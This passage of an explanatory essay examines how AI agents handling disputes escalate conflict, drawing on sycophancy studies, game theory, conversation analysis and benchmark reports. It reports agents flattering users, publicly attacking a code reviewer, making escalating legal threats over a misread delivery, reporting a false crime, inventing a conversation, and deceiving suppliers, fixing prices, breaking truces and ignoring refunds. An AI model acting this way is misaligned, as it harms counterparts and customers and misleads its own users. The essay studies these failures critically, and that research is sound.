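The tenant might tell the agent that the office has ignored every request for weeks, but leave out that the tenant returned the keys two days late, changed phone numbers in the same week and has an unpaid electricity bill. The tenant need not be lying. People describe a dispute from their own point of view, and the late keys may seem irrelevant to someone who is owed 1,200 euros. The clerk might begin an account of the same dispute with the keys, and the clerk's agent would then be working from an account that is just as sincere and one-sided.

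A user's complaint is weaker evidence of bad faith than it feels. The previous section assumed, with invented figures, that 10% of letting offices in this situation are acting in bad faith. Suppose that 80% of tenants facing such an office would call it dishonest, and that half of the tenants facing an honest but late office would say the same. The complaint then multiplies the odds by 1.6 and raises the probability of bad faith from 10% to 15%. To raise it to 40%, tenants would have to be six times as likely to complain about a dishonest office as about an honest one, and few people who have waited ten days for their money distinguish between the two that well.

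Documents are more reliable than a user's characterisations because the user's mood affects them less. The lease's 30-day limit is the same whichever side reports it. But if the user concludes "They're stalling" and the agent records that in its working notes as a fact, the agent will interpret the clerk's next message on the assumption that it's true.

Language models are known to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on moral conflicts by presenting models with each side's story in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong.

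*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how such agreement affects people. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. People who had talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers as better, which gives a company that trains on user ratings a reason not to fix the sycophancy.

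A longer history with a user may harden an agent's position further. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jain and others in which models agreed with users more when they had the record of earlier conversations. A personal agent normally has such a record, often covering months.

Together these findings suggest how a quarrel could grow before the other party replies. An annoyed tenant might describe the office unfairly, and the agent might agree, leaving the tenant more certain and willing to authorise a harsher email than they would have written alone. Each step is plausible, but the experiments cover only the conversation between user and model, not what the model writes to the other party. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may side with users less.

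Researchers could test the missing step fairly easily by writing one dispute with an agreed set of facts, briefing a model as the tenant's agent in some runs and as the letting office's agent in others, and comparing the emails. In each run, they could also ask the model how likely the other side is to be acting in bad faith. If both versions of the agent think the other side is probably dishonest, that suspicion comes from the briefs, since the facts are the same.

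An agent can avoid this error and still take its user's side. A good lawyer argues one side in public while privately estimating how the case looks from the other. The agent should likewise write a firm letter about the tenant's deposit, and it can do so without believing that the clerk is dishonest.

### An agent told not to stand down

The agents in these experiments had ordinary instructions. In February 2026, an agent with much more combative instructions attacked a volunteer by name online.

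The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and his work includes reviewing code that strangers submit. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a change for an issue labelled "Good first issue", about a possible minor speedup. The code was clearly written by an AI, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied in the same thread with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The AI Incident Database now has an entry for the incident under the agent's name, MJ Rathbun, and also holds Shambaugh's follow-up account, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

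Open-source projects routinely close requests, and a harmless explanation was available for this one. Projects use that label for easy tasks that newcomers can learn from, so an AI that completes one quickly defeats the label's purpose. The agent's post instead blamed the decision on a fault in Shambaugh. In a person, this would look like hostile attribution, but we can't tell from the post whether the agent had concluded that Shambaugh was prejudiced or had just produced the argument that best served its side.

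The person who ran the agent later came forward. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account of this, listed by the Longterm Wiki, the operator neither ordered the attack nor reviewed it before publication, and let the agent run for six more days. The agent used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

However, the operator had given the agent a personality, and its instructions included the line "Don't stand down". The operator had also discouraged it from asking for help, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me".

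Each instruction makes the other more dangerous. Telling an agent to hold its ground does little harm when the agent is right, and a user with a valid claim may want exactly that. But the agent has to decide for itself whether it is right, and the instruction makes it treat disagreement as something to resist. If the agent had asked the operator, who had no quarrel with matplotlib, it might have gotten a second opinion. The second instruction, "you respond," removed that chance. It was also very broad, covering both a one-line thank-you and a public attack.

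How much the agent did by itself remains uncertain. Shambaugh gave the highest odds to the agent having acted on its own, but did not rule out that the operator had directed it. If the operator did direct the attack, this is an ordinary case of a person using software to harass someone, and we can learn little from it about agents' judgment.

Even if the likelier version is true, we can't tell from one incident how much the personality contributed. Other agents with similar instructions may have had code rejected and moved on, and nobody would have written about them. The same model might also have published the post without the line "Don't stand down". An experimenter could test this by replaying the rejection many times, with and without that line and with and without permission to consult the operator, and counting the attacks. The closest experiments so far vary the warmth and dominance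 in an agent's prompt.

The setting may also have mattered. An agent told to bargain hard in Anthropic's marketplace could move on to another listing after a refusal, but the agent in the matplotlib thread had an instruction that ruled out accepting a refusal and only one reviewer, who had already refused.

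## How one sharp reply leads to another

If the agent in the deposit case threatens to go to court, the clerk will probably answer more coldly, and the agent may take that as a reason to make a harsher threat. Game theorists have studied loops like this since the 1980s, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses the usual payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 1 if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the other gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S).

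A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. In a correspondence, cooperating roughly means sending a civil answer that moves the matter along, and defecting means sending a sharp or obstructive one.

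Correspondents usually write more than once, and repetition changes the problem because a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated game against each other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

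### One misread move

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. Geritz (2011) explains in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* that the strategy is weak when a player can misinterpret the other's move, for example when player A mistakes B's cooperation in round 1 for a defection.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate (A sees a defection) | 3 | 3 |
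| 2 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |

In round 2, A retaliates for something B didn't do, while B cooperates because A cooperated in round 1. In round 3, B retaliates for A's last move, and A cooperates because B has just cooperated. Since each keeps copying the other's last move, A's one error leaves them taking turns to punish each other, and they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

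A second error can end this feud or deepen it. At any point in the feud, one player is about to defect and the other is about to cooperate. If the error turns the defection into cooperation, they are at peace again. If it turns the cooperation into a defection, both defect and keep defecting. Either player's error ends a spell of peace, but only one particular player's error leads from the feud back to peace, so over time the pair spends twice as long feuding as at peace. The same holds for mutual defection. With random errors in both directions, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time at peace, half in the feud and a quarter in mutual defection:

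¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round

Tit-for-tat players who misread one move in a thousand do as badly in the long run as those who misread one in twenty. Rarer errors start fewer feuds, but each feud lasts longer because it takes another error to end it. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) found that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare.

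The average of 2.25 depends on players mistaking defection for cooperation as often as the reverse. If hostile misreadings are three times as common as charitable ones, each player cooperates only a quarter of the time in the long run, and the average falls to about 1.69. If players never mistake defection for cooperation, they end in permanent mutual defection and get 1 point a round. Even a small bias towards hostile readings would therefore do harm, though researchers have neither established nor ruled out such a bias in disputes between strangers.

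Taking turns to write also makes things worse. If A retaliates by mistake, B retaliates in response, A copies B, and every later message is hostile until another error interrupts the pattern. If errors are equally common in both directions, such a pair spends half its time at 3 points and half at 1, for an average of 2.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, which a player can show without inviting exploitation. A generous tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation but lets a fraction q of defections go without retaliating. How large q can safely be depends on what an opponent could gain by exploiting it.

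An opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 2 points in the round where it defects. The generous player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q. If it does, the opponent loses R − S = 3 points. The opponent gains nothing overall if its expected loss, 3(1 − q), is at least 2, so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

An opponent could also defect in every round, getting 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise. This averages 5q + (1 − q), which is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as q is at most (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2. The smaller limit decides:

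q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

At exactly one third, a single defection breaks even, so a cautious player would forgive slightly less.

When two such players meet, the retaliation caused by a misreading usually ends soon. If A mistakes B's move for a defection, A retaliates with probability 2/3. B then retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, so the chance of a second retaliation is 4/9, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. The pair loses a point with each one, because they share 5 points in that round instead of 6. A tit-for-tat pair loses a point in every round until the next error. If each player misreads one move in a hundred, generous players still average about 2.98 points each per round, though about 13% of misreadings lead to five or more retaliations.

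How well generosity works depends on the other players' strategies. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund simulated competition among 99 randomly chosen strategies and one very close to tit-for-tat. Strategies that almost always defected spread first, by exploiting the forgiving ones. As the forgiving strategies died out, the near-copy of tit-for-tat took over. A more generous strategy, which forgave about a third of defections, replaced it only after that. Generosity therefore suits an agent that deals mostly with honest offices better than one that deals with professional swindlers, who would exploit it as the defectors did early in the simulation.

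The main alternative to generosity is contrition. A contrite tit-for-tat player who has defected by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so the cycle of defection ends. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but that contrition restored cooperation even faster against players who had.

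But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, as when someone means to cooperate and defects by accident, so the player at fault can know it. If A instead misreads B's cooperation as defection and retaliates, A sincerely believes that B defected first, while B sees A defect for no reason. Each waits for the other to make amends. Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrition fails in this case and the players retaliate in turn, like tit-for-tat players. An agent told to apologise when it is in the wrong has the same problem if it has misread the clerk, because it does not know that it is in the wrong. Generosity still works because it doesn't depend on knowing who was at fault.

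Boerlijst and colleagues also discuss a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Two Pavlov players recover from a misreading after two bad rounds. But against a player who always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round and gets nothing in return.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the version of the game in which players take turns, as correspondents do. The most successful cooperative strategy was to retaliate once and then try to cooperate again, even if the other player had defected a second time. If both players do this, a misreading leads each to send one sharp message before they return to cooperating.

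### Where a dispute departs from the game

A defector in the game gains at once, but a sharp email often gains its sender nothing. The tenant gets no more money by calling the clerk dishonest. If the temptation T falls to 3, the reward for cooperating, both limits on q rise to 1 and a player can safely forgive everything. The one-third limit therefore applies to concessions, such as letting a missed deadline pass, and not to tone. An agent can overlook every rude remark and still insist on the full 1,200 euros.

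The long-run averages also depend on hundreds of rounds of play, while a deposit dispute may last only six emails. Players in the game can return to cooperation in any round, but a clerk who has sent the file to a lawyer may be unable to get it back. Disputants can also explain themselves. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* describes a model in which players can apologise after breaking an agreement. Forgiveness survives in the model only if apologies are sincere, which depends on how much a player gives up to make one. An agent gives up nothing by writing a graceful apology, so its counterpart has reason to give the words alone little weight.

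The game's most important difference from a real quarrel, as far as escalation is concerned, is that every defection does the same harm. The model can explain why a quarrel continues, but not why the messages in a real one get harsher.

### People answer in kind, and then some

In *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiations* (1998), Brett, Shapiro and Lytle analysed what people said while negotiating a simulated dispute. They distinguished talk about interests (what a party needs and why), appeals to rights (such as a contract or a rule) and uses of power (such as threats). Negotiators tended to reply with the same kind of talk they had just heard, but one who replied differently could break the pattern.

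Even a polite appeal to rights can start an argument. The tenant's agent does nothing wrong by quoting the lease's 30-day limit, but the natural reply is to quote another clause, perhaps the one about returning keys on time. The two sides may then argue for several emails about who broke which rule, when the clerk could have found out in one email that the landlord hadn't yet signed a form.

People also misjudge the size of their own replies. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's finger through a small device. They told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had, and neither person knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% with every turn, enough to more than triple it in four turns. The researchers attribute this to the brain dampening the feeling of forces the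 body itself produces, so each person's own press felt lighter than it was. People matched a force much more accurately when they controlled it with a joystick.

The brain does not dampen an email in this way, so the experiment shows only that two people who both mean to be fair can still escalate. Experiments with money are closer to a dispute. Keysar, Converse and colleagues (2008), in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, found that people repaid giving in equal measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even when both acts left them with the same amount. Taking also tended to escalate over repeated turns.

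Small increases in harshness compound. If each reply is 10% harsher than the message it answers, harshness nearly doubles in seven replies. If one side replies 30% more harshly and the other 30% more mildly, harshness falls by 9% with each full exchange (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91). Nobody can measure the harshness of an email this precisely, but whether it grows depends on the combined effect of both sides' replies, so one side can sometimes stop the growth alone.

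Email makes these habits harder to control. In *Conflict Escalation*, Friedman and Currall (2003) draw on earlier research to propose a theory of why disputes get worse by email. Writers get no reaction while they compose, so they can build a whole message on a misunderstanding before anyone corrects it. They also have few social cues to remind them that a person will read it. Long emails let them pile up complaints, and readers can keep rereading an offensive sentence. In a phone call, the clerk could have interrupted the agent's second sentence to say that the landlord was on holiday.

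### What changes when an agent writes the replies

Someone who is angry at noon can leave an email in drafts until the next morning or show it to a friend. An agent usually answers as soon as it has processed the message, and two agents could exchange twenty emails before either user looked. A pause alone would probably help an agent less than a person, because a model that reads the thread the next day will be working from the same text. The pause is useful if something new can arrive in the meantime, such as the payment or a message from the user.

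Speed also changes what counts as a long silence. The *Safety Report* (2025) from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, describes an agent that acted as chief executive of a real vending-machine business. Customers had asked for refunds, and the company's staff, who handled these by hand, did not respond for a while. In its notes, the agent recorded more than 30 minutes without an answer and described an apocalypse in which the "empire" faced annihilation. It also created many practically meaningless tasks in the same language. Few people would notice a half-hour gap in their email, but an agent that keeps running can write dozens of notes about the lack of a reply in that time.

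Those notes matter because a language model generates each message from the text it is given, which normally includes the thread and its own earlier output. If it called the clerk dishonest on Monday, the accusation is part of its input on Tuesday. A person rereading Monday's email can remember being tired when they wrote it, but the agent has only the accusation unless its records explain or correct it.

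Andon Labs reports that many models' language became more hyperbolic over time as they interacted with themselves and with other models. The effect was often greatest between agents, and it was not limited to anger. When a customer suggested selling gym passes, one agent promised a proposal within two hours, and the chief executive agent called the idea "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. This seems more like a habit of matching and exceeding the tone of earlier messages than a grudge, and the same habit would make an irritated thread angrier. Andon Labs saw no agent act on the talk of empire by seeking power, but in extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

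Researchers could measure how earlier messages influence a model by taking a thread that has turned hostile and asking for the next reply twice, once with the thread as written and once with a neutral summary containing the same facts, offers and dates. A milder reply to the summary would mean that the wording was driving the hostility, rather than the facts of the dispute.

Agents have also made threats easier to produce. A person who threatens to sue has usually had to look up the procedure and think about the fee, so the threat is some evidence of how serious that person is. An agent can produce a formal notice with legal citations, a deadline and an itemised claim in a few seconds, and recipients who know this will discount such letters. An agent that reads their silence as defiance may then send a larger threat just as easily.

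### A misread delivery and a demand for $30,926.50

The best-documented cases of agents escalating conflicts in their correspondence come from models that their makers have long since replaced. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with $500, paid $2 a day to operate the machine and bought stock by emailing wholesalers. Another model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a sub-agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

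The trouble usually began with a harmless mistake about a delivery. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected arrival date. When that date came, the agent assumed the goods were there and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, and if the goods weren't there yet, the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only needed to wait for the delivery notice or check the inventory again.

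In one run of a simulation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods later arrived, but Haiku kept emailing the supplier every day. It gave 30 days' notice of legal action, then repeatedly shortened the notice until it was one second.

By then it had paid 77 days of fees, and in its email it called Everett's response "DELIBERATELY EVASIVE". It demanded $272.50 for the goods, $154 for the fees and at least $30,500 for the destruction of its business, a total of $30,926.50, more than a hundred times the price of the goods. It later told its sub-agent to prepare a small claims case and a press release, and after 124 days it put the damages at $54,520.50, although the goods had been available almost the whole time.

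This resembles hostile attribution more than a tit-for-tat game, in which each player responds to a real defection by the other. The published excerpts include no hostile message from Everett, who may have sent only polite answers that Haiku took for evasion. If so, Haiku was escalating mostly in response to its own earlier emails, and a patient counterpart would not have been enough to stop it.

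In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same mistake about a delivery and also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent an "executive escalation" and announced that it had closed the business. When the ordinary $2 fee kept appearing, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When asked to continue, it said that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. By its own count, $24 had been stolen, and it still had $476.

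A better model would not necessarily have been safe. Sonnet had the highest average final net worth of any model tested, $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied very widely between runs, and users of a personal agent may care more about the run in which it writes to the FBI than about its average.

The misreading alone does not explain the threats. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same error, looked for someone who could resolve it, and later stopped calling its tools correctly, typing out commands that had no effect for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly concluded that it was almost out of money and gave up. Neither account includes threats against a supplier. The traces don't show what else turned Haiku's confusion into accusation.

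A full memory does not explain it either. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167) across models between when that memory filled up and when sales stopped. They did not test whether the angry wording in memory mattered.

One agent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It had declared its business dead, but more than 800 messages later it reread an old email and saw from the date that the email had arrived after the failed attempt to stock the machine. The agent realised that the goods had come, had the sub-agent fill the machine and started selling again. Nobody had calmed it down or argued with it, and the email had been in its inbox for most of that time.

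In a milder case from 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with Andon Labs staff doing the restocking. The agent made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service.

### Newer models and deliberate sharp practice

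Andon Labs' reports on later models describe a different problem. These agents seem to understand their situation well enough, and some mistreat suppliers, rivals and customers because it is profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had used deception and sought power to win. The company found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, which joined price cartels less often than its predecessors but performed worse.

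Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a partial step back. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In five competitive runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In its private reasoning, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Haiku seems to have mistaken Everett for a cheat, whereas Fable 5's false claim to the supplier was deliberate.

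TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented rival bids and broke 11 truces with competing agents, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Claude paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. The test gave it little sign of one, since every complaint to management produced the same automated acknowledgement.

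A rival that retaliates after Opus 5 breaks a truce has read the situation correctly, and forgiving every breach would only invite more. But a rival often can't tell a deliberate betrayal from an honest mistake, because both look hostile and neither has a visible reason. Each betrayal therefore makes it more reasonable to suspect the next agent that makes an honest mistake.

An agent can also be too trusting. Andon Labs' second version of the benchmark includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and Futurism reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.1 had struggled there mostly because it trusted its suppliers too much. In one case, it paid before receiving an order specification. Correcting Haiku's suspicion by making an agent believe everyone would not help its users.

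None of these later reports describes another run in which an agent misread a delivery and escalated to months of legal threats. This is some evidence of progress, since the models have become far better at running the business. But Andon Labs focused mainly on collusion, deception and profits, and has not published how often newer agents accuse an innocent supplier. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by delaying honest suppliers' deliveries at random and recording what the agents write before the goods arrive.

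Instructions can restrain some deliberate escalation. In a test described by TechRepublic, AI models managed other AI agents, and a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation across the models. The instruction would do less to restrain an agent that had misread a delivery and thought it was reporting a crime.

An owner who looked only at profit would notice one of these failures but might reward the other. Haiku's runs ended with an average of $373.36, less than the $500 it started with, so the owner would have known that something was wrong. Opus 5 set a record, but it didn't have to treat customers the way it did to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 in refunds over the same kind of runs and still won.

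## How people notice and fix misunderstandings

People often misunderstand each other in conversation, and they usually sort it out within seconds. Conversation analysts, who closely study recordings of everyday talk, have worked out how. The classic account is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977). The paper uses the term "repair" rather than "correction" because people also stop to fix things that are not mistakes, as when a speaker tries to remember a name, and leave many real mistakes uncorrected.

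### Who signals the trouble and who fixes it

Pointing out a problem and fixing it are separate steps, and either the speaker or the listener can take each one. The speaker often does both, as in "this year, I mean this quarter". Sometimes the listener points out the problem and the speaker fixes it. In one recording, someone confirmed that Al was there that day, another person asked "He is?", and the first changed the answer to "Well he was." A listener can also supply a name the speaker has forgotten, or replace the speaker's word with a better one.

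Speakers fix most of the problems in their own talk. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, using "preference" to describe a pattern in conversation, not what anyone wants. Speakers get the first chance because they can correct themselves mid-sentence or just after it. Listeners seldom interrupt to point out a problem, and they often wait a moment longer than usual before raising it, which gives the speaker another chance.

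When listeners do step in, they mostly point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even if they already know the correction. In one conversation, Ken mentioned "that waiter over there", Al asked "Waiter?", and Ken said "Waitress, sorry." Al then said "That's better", which suggests that he already knew the right word.

Correcting someone else outright is rarer and more delicate. A listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it could answer it instead, so a correction seems to do more than clear up a misunderstanding, and speakers often take it as disagreement. People who correct others tend to soften the correction, as in "Quail, I think." The main exception Schegloff and colleagues noticed was parents talking to children, which may be one reason adults can find a correction condescending.

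In the deposit case, the clerk wrote "As I said", but the agent can't find an earlier message. If the agent answers "You haven't said this before", it is correcting the clerk, and it will be wrong if the office phoned the tenant. It could instead write "I can't find an earlier message about this. Did I miss one?" The clerk can then mention the phone call, or notice that there wasn't one, without having to defend themselves.

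### Three ways to ask

A listener who makes an open request, such as "Sorry?" or "Huh?", signals that something went wrong but not what. A question about one part, such as "Which form?", shows that the listener understood the rest. The listener can also offer a candidate understanding, such as "You mean it was sent Monday?", for the speaker to confirm or reject.

Schegloff and colleagues ranked these forms from weak to strong by how precisely they locate the trouble. People sometimes break off a weaker form to use a stronger one, and they move to a stronger form if the first question fails. One listener, trying to find out where a cousin taught, asked "Where?", then "Columbia?" and finally "You mean Manhattan?"

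That ranking came from English conversations. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, 2015) tested it in 12 languages from eight families on five continents, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of informal talk between relatives and friends, they counted 2,053 times a listener signalled trouble, an average of one every 1.4 minutes. The same three forms made up about 92% of cases. If people who know each other well need to ask this often, an agent writing to a stranger will probably need to ask too.

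In every language, people tended to make the most specific repair request they could. The estimated chance that a repair request would be open was 39% under ordinary conditions, 78% when noise had interfered, and 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. Noise and distraction both make it likely that the listener missed the words. If an open request had already failed, the chance that the next one would also be open was 17%.

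This preference is considerate, because a more specific question takes more work to ask and less to answer. In the transcripts, open requests averaged 3.7 characters, questions about one part 10.4, and candidate understandings 13.0. People usually answer "Huh?" by repeating the whole remark, while a candidate understanding may need only a "yeah". Together, the question and answer were about as long, on average, as the remark that caused the trouble. An agent can write a longer question with almost no effort, so sending a busy clerk a vague one saves the agent very little and gives the clerk more work.

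### When the reply gives the error away

Listeners can ask these questions only when they know something is unclear. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) explains how speakers catch many of the misunderstandings that listeners don't notice. Someone who replies "Fine" to "How are you?" shows that they took the words as a question about their own condition and judged that it didn't call for a long story. People rarely intend to show how they understood something, but every reply does so to some extent, and the first speaker can compare that understanding with what they meant.

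If a reply shows that the listener misunderstood, the first speaker can say "No, I meant..." Schegloff calls this third-position repair because the correction comes third, after the misunderstood remark and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding.

He gives an example from a civil defence headquarters, where a press officer named Annie was collecting information for the media. She asked the chief engineer, Zebrach, "Which ones are closed, and which ones are open?" She meant roads, but Zebrach thought she meant shelters. The question made sense to him that way, so he had no reason to ask what she meant. He answered "Most of 'em" and began pointing, saying "This, this, this".

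Zebrach's answer showed Annie what he had understood, and she interrupted while he was still pointing: "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." She explicitly rejected his interpretation, then gave her own. Zebrach said "Oh!" and was quiet for eight seconds. He then checked that she wanted the closed roads and started again with "Broadway", this time answering her original question.

A third-position repair has up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker opens with a word such as "no". If the other person has responded as though to a complaint, the speaker next accepts that response. The speaker then rejects the wrong interpretation and gives the right one, usually introducing the right one with "I mean". Annie used only the last two parts.

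The acceptance matters most in a dispute. In another recording, a woman told her on-and-off boyfriend that people who kept answering "maybe" to her party invitation were bugging her. He hadn't given a firm answer either, and he apologised. She replied "No, that's okay" and only then explained that she understood, since the party was a late idea. By accepting the apology first, she avoided telling him he had been wrong to offer it.

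Sometimes the listener discovers the error one step later, which Schegloff calls fourth-position repair. A visiting researcher asked a receptionist whether she had a calendar, and she reached for the one on her desk. When he asked for one that hangs on the wall, she said "Oh, you want one."

Conversation has no other regular place for catching a misreading. One that both speakers miss may come to light if the subject matters again, or it may stay unnoticed. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes a rare case in which someone explained the trouble after the exchange containing it had ended.

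Third-position repair also requires the speaker to see what the misunderstanding was, which an agent often won't be able to do. A man who had lost his driving licence told a radio host that he worked in a driving school. The host took him for an instructor and asked what he did there. The caller, who only ran errands, couldn't see what was puzzling the host. He said "Excuse me?", and the host repeated the question. He then asked what the host meant by "in school", and this stronger question brought out the host's assumption. An agent that doesn't know about a phone call between the clerk and the tenant is in the caller's position and also has to ask.

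Speakers can also leave a misunderstanding uncorrected and get what they need another way. Betty asked her sister Ann whether Ann's husband had gone golfing, and Ann, thinking the question was about herself, complained that she couldn't go out in a boat for a long time. Betty sympathised and then asked "Bud wasn't playing golf?" as if for the first time. This is useful when the other person is already annoyed, because nobody has to tell them they misread anything. But they may still believe their first interpretation was right.

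### An argument about the word "there"

Schegloff also shows what can happen when a misreading isn't caught. During the Vietnam War, the host of an American radio programme was arguing with a caller about withdrawing troops. The host told a long story about the Korean War, then returned to Vietnam and said the United States was "there" to protect the South's territory. The caller, still thinking of Korea, asked whether Americans weren't "there" because of the United Nations.

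This question was reasonable about the war the caller had in mind but absurd about the one the host had in mind. The host asked where he had got "that cockeyed idea". When the caller said "What do you mean?", the host thought he was asking about the United Nations and repeated the phrase "U.N. doctrine". Neither asked which country the other was talking about. The host told the caller to check his facts and change his newspaper, and by the end they were almost shouting.

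The caller checked and rang back later in the programme with a page number from the 1968 *World Almanac*. This time the host began to wonder which war they were discussing. The caller said "I'm talking about Korea", and the quarrel ended within a few sentences. "That's why I was arguing with you," the host said, and he apologised.

The two men could tell something was wrong, because each kept hearing the other say things that could not be true. But people also say false things out of ignorance or stubbornness, and each man decided that the other was ignorant or stubborn rather than that they had misunderstood each other. The word "there" fitted both wars, so most of their replies sounded relevant and did not expose the error. They recovered only because the programme let callers ring back. After a similar argument by email, the agent and the clerk may have no reason to write again except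 to continue it.

The case suggests a quick test for an agent to use when a counterpart who has seemed competent says something plainly false. The agent can look for a word in the thread that the two sides might be using differently, and ask about it before challenging the claim. In the deposit dispute, that word might be "received", which could refer to the keys, the money or an email.

### What changes in writing

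Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, compared Facebook chats with spoken conversation and found that people fix communication problems in both. They argue that it is premature to assume online exchanges work differently from talk, and that they should be treated as an adaptation of it. In German WhatsApp chats, Mostovaia (2021), in *Other-initiations of repair in German Whats App chats*, found that readers flagged problems with question words and "Do you mean X?", much as in speech, and also with devices available only in writing, such as question marks and asterisks. The form a reader chose affected how the two people settled who was responsible for the problem and whether either lost face.

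Both studies concern chat, where the next message may arrive within seconds. According to Thaler (2025), in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, most research on repair in written chat has looked at writers who correct themselves, so there is much less evidence about how readers ask for clarification. The claims about email below are mostly inferred from how repair works in speech.

Asking a specific question matters even more in email than in conversation, because replies take longer. The listener who asked about Columbia got through three questions in a few seconds. In the deposit case, eight days passed between the agent's first email and the first reply from a person. At that pace, a vague question followed by a clearer one would take more than two weeks.

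Delay also separates a question from the message it is about. Dingemanse and colleagues found that the chance of an open request, such as "Huh?", fell from 39% to 16% when other talk had come in between, and to 31% when the original turn was long. They suggest that "Huh?" normally works because it comes right after the turn that caused the problem. By email, "Sorry?" may arrive two days and forty messages after the message it answers, and that message may be four paragraphs long.

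When an email is long, it is harder to tell from the reply what the recipient understood. Suppose the agent asks for a payment date, an itemised list of deductions, the inspection report and a reference, and the clerk answers "Friday should be fine." Friday could be the date of the payment or of the report, so the agent can tell how the clerk understood one request at most. It has learned nothing about the other three, and if it later complains that the office agreed to all four, the clerk will be justifiably surprised. A message with one question gets a reply that is much easier to check.

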